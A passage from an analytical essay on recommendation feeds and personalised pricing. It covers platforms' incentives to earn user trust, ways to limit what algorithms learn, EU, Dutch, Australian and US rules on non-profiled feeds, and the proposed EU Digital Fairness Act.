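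Cen and colleagues argue that users who can choose among several algorithms are at least as well off as they would be with any one of them. This assumes that users choose well, which is doubtful if they choose on impulse, and that the platform doesn't use the choice against them. If people who picked a chronological feed started seeing worse offers, for example, they would have to think strategically about that choice too.

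### When trust costs the platform money

Cen and colleagues accept that some platforms have no incentive to build trust. A platform may profit greatly from strategic behaviour, have little need for data for predicting how users would respond to a new algorithm, or face little risk of losing users.

How often users leave can determine which kind of feed earns a platform more. Suppose a platform earns $10 a month from each user with a feed that keeps people watching longer than they would like, and $9 with a feed they trust. The total it can expect from a user is the monthly revenue divided by the share of users who leave each month.

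| | Users who leave each month, current feed | Users who leave each month, trusted feed | Total revenue per user, current feed | Total revenue per user, trusted feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | 5% | 4% | $200 | $225 |
| No close rival | 2% | 1.9% | $500 | $474 |

The trusted feed pays for itself when the platform has close rivals. Otherwise, it does so only if the more reliable data are worth at least 50 cents a month per user.

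Platforms sometimes give up short-term engagement to keep users for longer. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and co-authors drew on the experience of people who had worked on large platforms. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than chronological order does, but that adding measures of quality can retain still more, even when it reduces engagement at first. A platform that aims to keep users for the long term may therefore treat them better than one that only maximizes immediate clicks. But if Allcott and colleagues are right that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, a feed that respected what people want on reflection would put a lot of revenue at risk.

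### Four limits on learning

Concrete rules could protect users even where a platform has little financial reason to protect them. Compliance with some of these rules could be much easier for an outsider to check than compliance with others.

A platform could keep opt-outs and "Not interested" presses out of the data it uses to increase engagement. Suppose many of the people who reject betting videos are trying to give up gambling, and 30% of them would watch the next one to the end, compared with 10% of other users. A model trained to maximise viewing could learn from the rejections to show these people more betting videos. To prevent this, the platform could withhold the rejections from that model and use them only to remove videos from its final list. It would also have to discard the viewing data from just before each rejection. It could still count how many people rejected each video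 to help find bad ones.

Outsiders would struggle to check this rule, because they can see the feed but not the training data. Suppose betting videos make up 10% of the feed for one group of test accounts and 12% for another group that has rejected them. A researcher would need about 3,800 videos from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every video were an independent draw. The result still wouldn't show which data caused the difference. An auditor who could inspect the training code and logs would have a much better chance of telling whether the platform had followed the rule.

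It is easier to test whether an explicit request overrides later behaviour. Trattner distinguishes between reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause should last for the stated time even if the user reads an article on the topic, while a "show less" request could still adapt to what the user does. Trattner would also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and would require platforms to explain what they show in its place. The paired test accounts described earlier would show whether a paused topic came back early.

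Ranking posts by users' stated wishes has drawbacks too. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and co-authors asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts. Ranking by these ratings instead of by predicted engagement reduced angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. But it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people rated posts from their own side more highly.

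Deleting old data would help most when users can't undo an earlier action. If a face-recognition company had to delete every photograph after a year, a cloak would need to work for only that year, because the company couldn't keep the photograph indefinitely while waiting for a better model. But deleting the records isn't enough if the platform keeps what it learned from them. Suppose a feed updates its estimate of someone's interests each week by combining 90% of the old estimate with 10% from new behaviour. Ten weeks after the platform deletes the original records, they still determine 35% of the estimate.

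Deletion therefore has to cover profiles and models as well. The US Federal Trade Commission required this in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. An outsider can test whether a deleted interest reappears in a feed, but can't prove that no copy of the data exists.

Finally, a platform could commit to how its prices or rankings will respond to behaviour. A shop might promise never to charge a returning customer more than a new one, which would remove the ratchet effect for its customers. Two shoppers with different histories could check this by comparing the prices they are shown for the same item at the same moment. A promise about rankings is much harder to verify. Publishing the code isn't enough, because a ranking also depends on the trained model and the user's data, and outsiders can't be sure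 the company runs the code it has published.

A commitment also needs a penalty for breaking it, which a law or an enforceable contract can supply. Without a penalty, the platform, like the lender, is tempted to break the commitment once people have stopped gaming its rule.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates what platforms must offer, with stricter rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Platforms that offer several ways to order a feed must give users direct access to that choice. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess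 someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour.

Article 38 limits how a platform chooses what to show but doesn't limit what it records. Someone who picks the option without profiling can click without changing that feed, but their clicks may still affect the personalised version if they return to it. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a complete reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect children.

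The law also doesn't explicitly specify how long a choice must last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. Users might have had to make the same choice every time they opened an app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users and make it easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The court treated a setting that kept reverting as a manipulative design, which the Digital Services Act forbids.

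The ruling came in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, and Meta said it would appeal. Meta argued that the European Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, and that separate national rulings threaten the single market. Meta has a point about consistency, but the case also shows that a private group can win without access to a platform's models. Anyone could open the app and see that the setting had changed back.

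In September, Australia's government published a draft law that would let people over 16 replace the algorithmic feed with posts from accounts they follow (Bradbury, 2026, *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun*). Platforms would have to ask both new and existing users which feed they want, and keep that setting until the user changed it. The measure is part of a wider duty of care, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December, and the government expected to bring it to Parliament before Christmas.

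In the United States, a similar option has come from a lawsuit. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that its platforms were addictive and dangerous to children, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The settlement's first change was an option for American teenagers to leave Instagram's algorithm, reported on 2 December (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). Adults don't get this option (Bell, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, 2026). Meta can evidently provide such a feed, and American adults lack it because nothing obliges the company to offer it to them.

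### What happens when people leave the personalised feed

Few people seem to leave a personalised feed without a prompt. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and co-authors studied almost 5,000 American users of X. About three-quarters were using the algorithmic feed when the experiment began, although the chronological one was a tab away. The Australian plan to ask everyone could therefore have a much larger effect than a right that people can use only by finding a setting in a menu. But people may later regret their answer, because the drawbacks of a chronological feed become clear only with use.

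The largest test of those drawbacks took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and co-authors moved a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with people who kept the usual algorithmic feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The chronological group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram.

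Participants saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Other researchers have since pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm to limit misinformation around the election, so the comparison might have come out differently at another time.

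Platforms can cite the fall in viewing time as evidence that people found the chronological feed less useful. Instagram made a related point in 2021, when it said that people had been missing 70% of the posts in their feeds before it dropped chronological order in 2016. But if people watch more than they want to, spending less time may be a benefit. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It would help to know how users rated each feed after a few months and whether they chose to keep it.

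Online shopping gives clearer evidence that refusing profiling has a downside. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), by Tianshu Sun and co-authors, describes an experiment in which Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random sample of more than half a million customers. The recommendations became more concentrated on popular products, and clicks and purchases fell sharply. Small sellers of niche products suffered most. People with unusual tastes may therefore lose more by refusing profiling than people with mainstream tastes.

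Leaving the algorithm may also fail to undo its influence. In the seven-week X experiment in 2023, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several political questions. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Gauthier and co-authors suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. Although a chronological feed uses no profile, it still draws on a list of accounts that the algorithm helped to build.

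### Personalised prices and the Digital Fairness Act

Existing European rules mostly regulate what sellers disclose about personalised prices. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must tell customers if it has used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but it doesn't have to explain which data raised or lowered the price. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, equality laws prohibit sellers from using traits such as race, sex or disability to set prices.

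New York has a blunter disclosure rule. Since November 2025, most businesses that use personal data to set a price by algorithm have had to say so next to the price. The National Retail Federation, which represents shops, sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to publish a misleading warning, since the same methods can produce discounts. Shoppers can learn from the notice when it might be worth trying a private window or another shop, but not whether their price is higher or lower than other people's.

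The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law.

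Its rule on prices is narrow. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling only if three things were true:

- The pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm.
- The customer is a minor or vulnerable.
- The seller knows this with reasonable certainty.

The rule wouldn't require sellers to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also lets sellers comply without checking. A pricing algorithm could learn to charge more to people who return to the same page late at night, even if no one at the company knows that many of them are in distress.

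BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, had asked for much more. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for personalised content to be off by default and for a general ban, with exceptions, on prices based on tracking or profiling.

A general ban could leave buyers worse off, however. In the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues, a single seller earned more, and its buyers gained less, when everyone could hide their purchases for free. A law that stopped the seller from using purchase records would have the same effect. Competition could change this result, and the model leaves out the harm of singling out desperate people. Still, lawmakers have reason to distinguish between markets instead of assuming that uniform prices are always lower.

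Other parts of the proposal may matter more for feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover a design that manipulates people into scrolling for longer, even if they never buy anything. The Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for serious cross-border breaches.

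Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much for users to do. Trattner similarly argues that feed controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Both objections also apply to most of the feed-choice laws, since a right to switch off profiling does little for people who don't know about it. A rule about what the platform may learn protects everyone, including them.

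Lawmakers also have to allow for adaptation. A platform that tests thousands of designs and keeps whatever holds people's attention may find a manipulative one that no law mentions, even if nobody intended it. Changing a law usually takes years, so legislators move first and platforms respond to the rules they set. The proposal tries to shorten the delay by letting the Commission add new designs to a list of banned practices without another law. It would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. If Parliament and the member states keep that provision, a company couldn't defend a setting that quietly switched itself back by arguing that it wasn't on the list.
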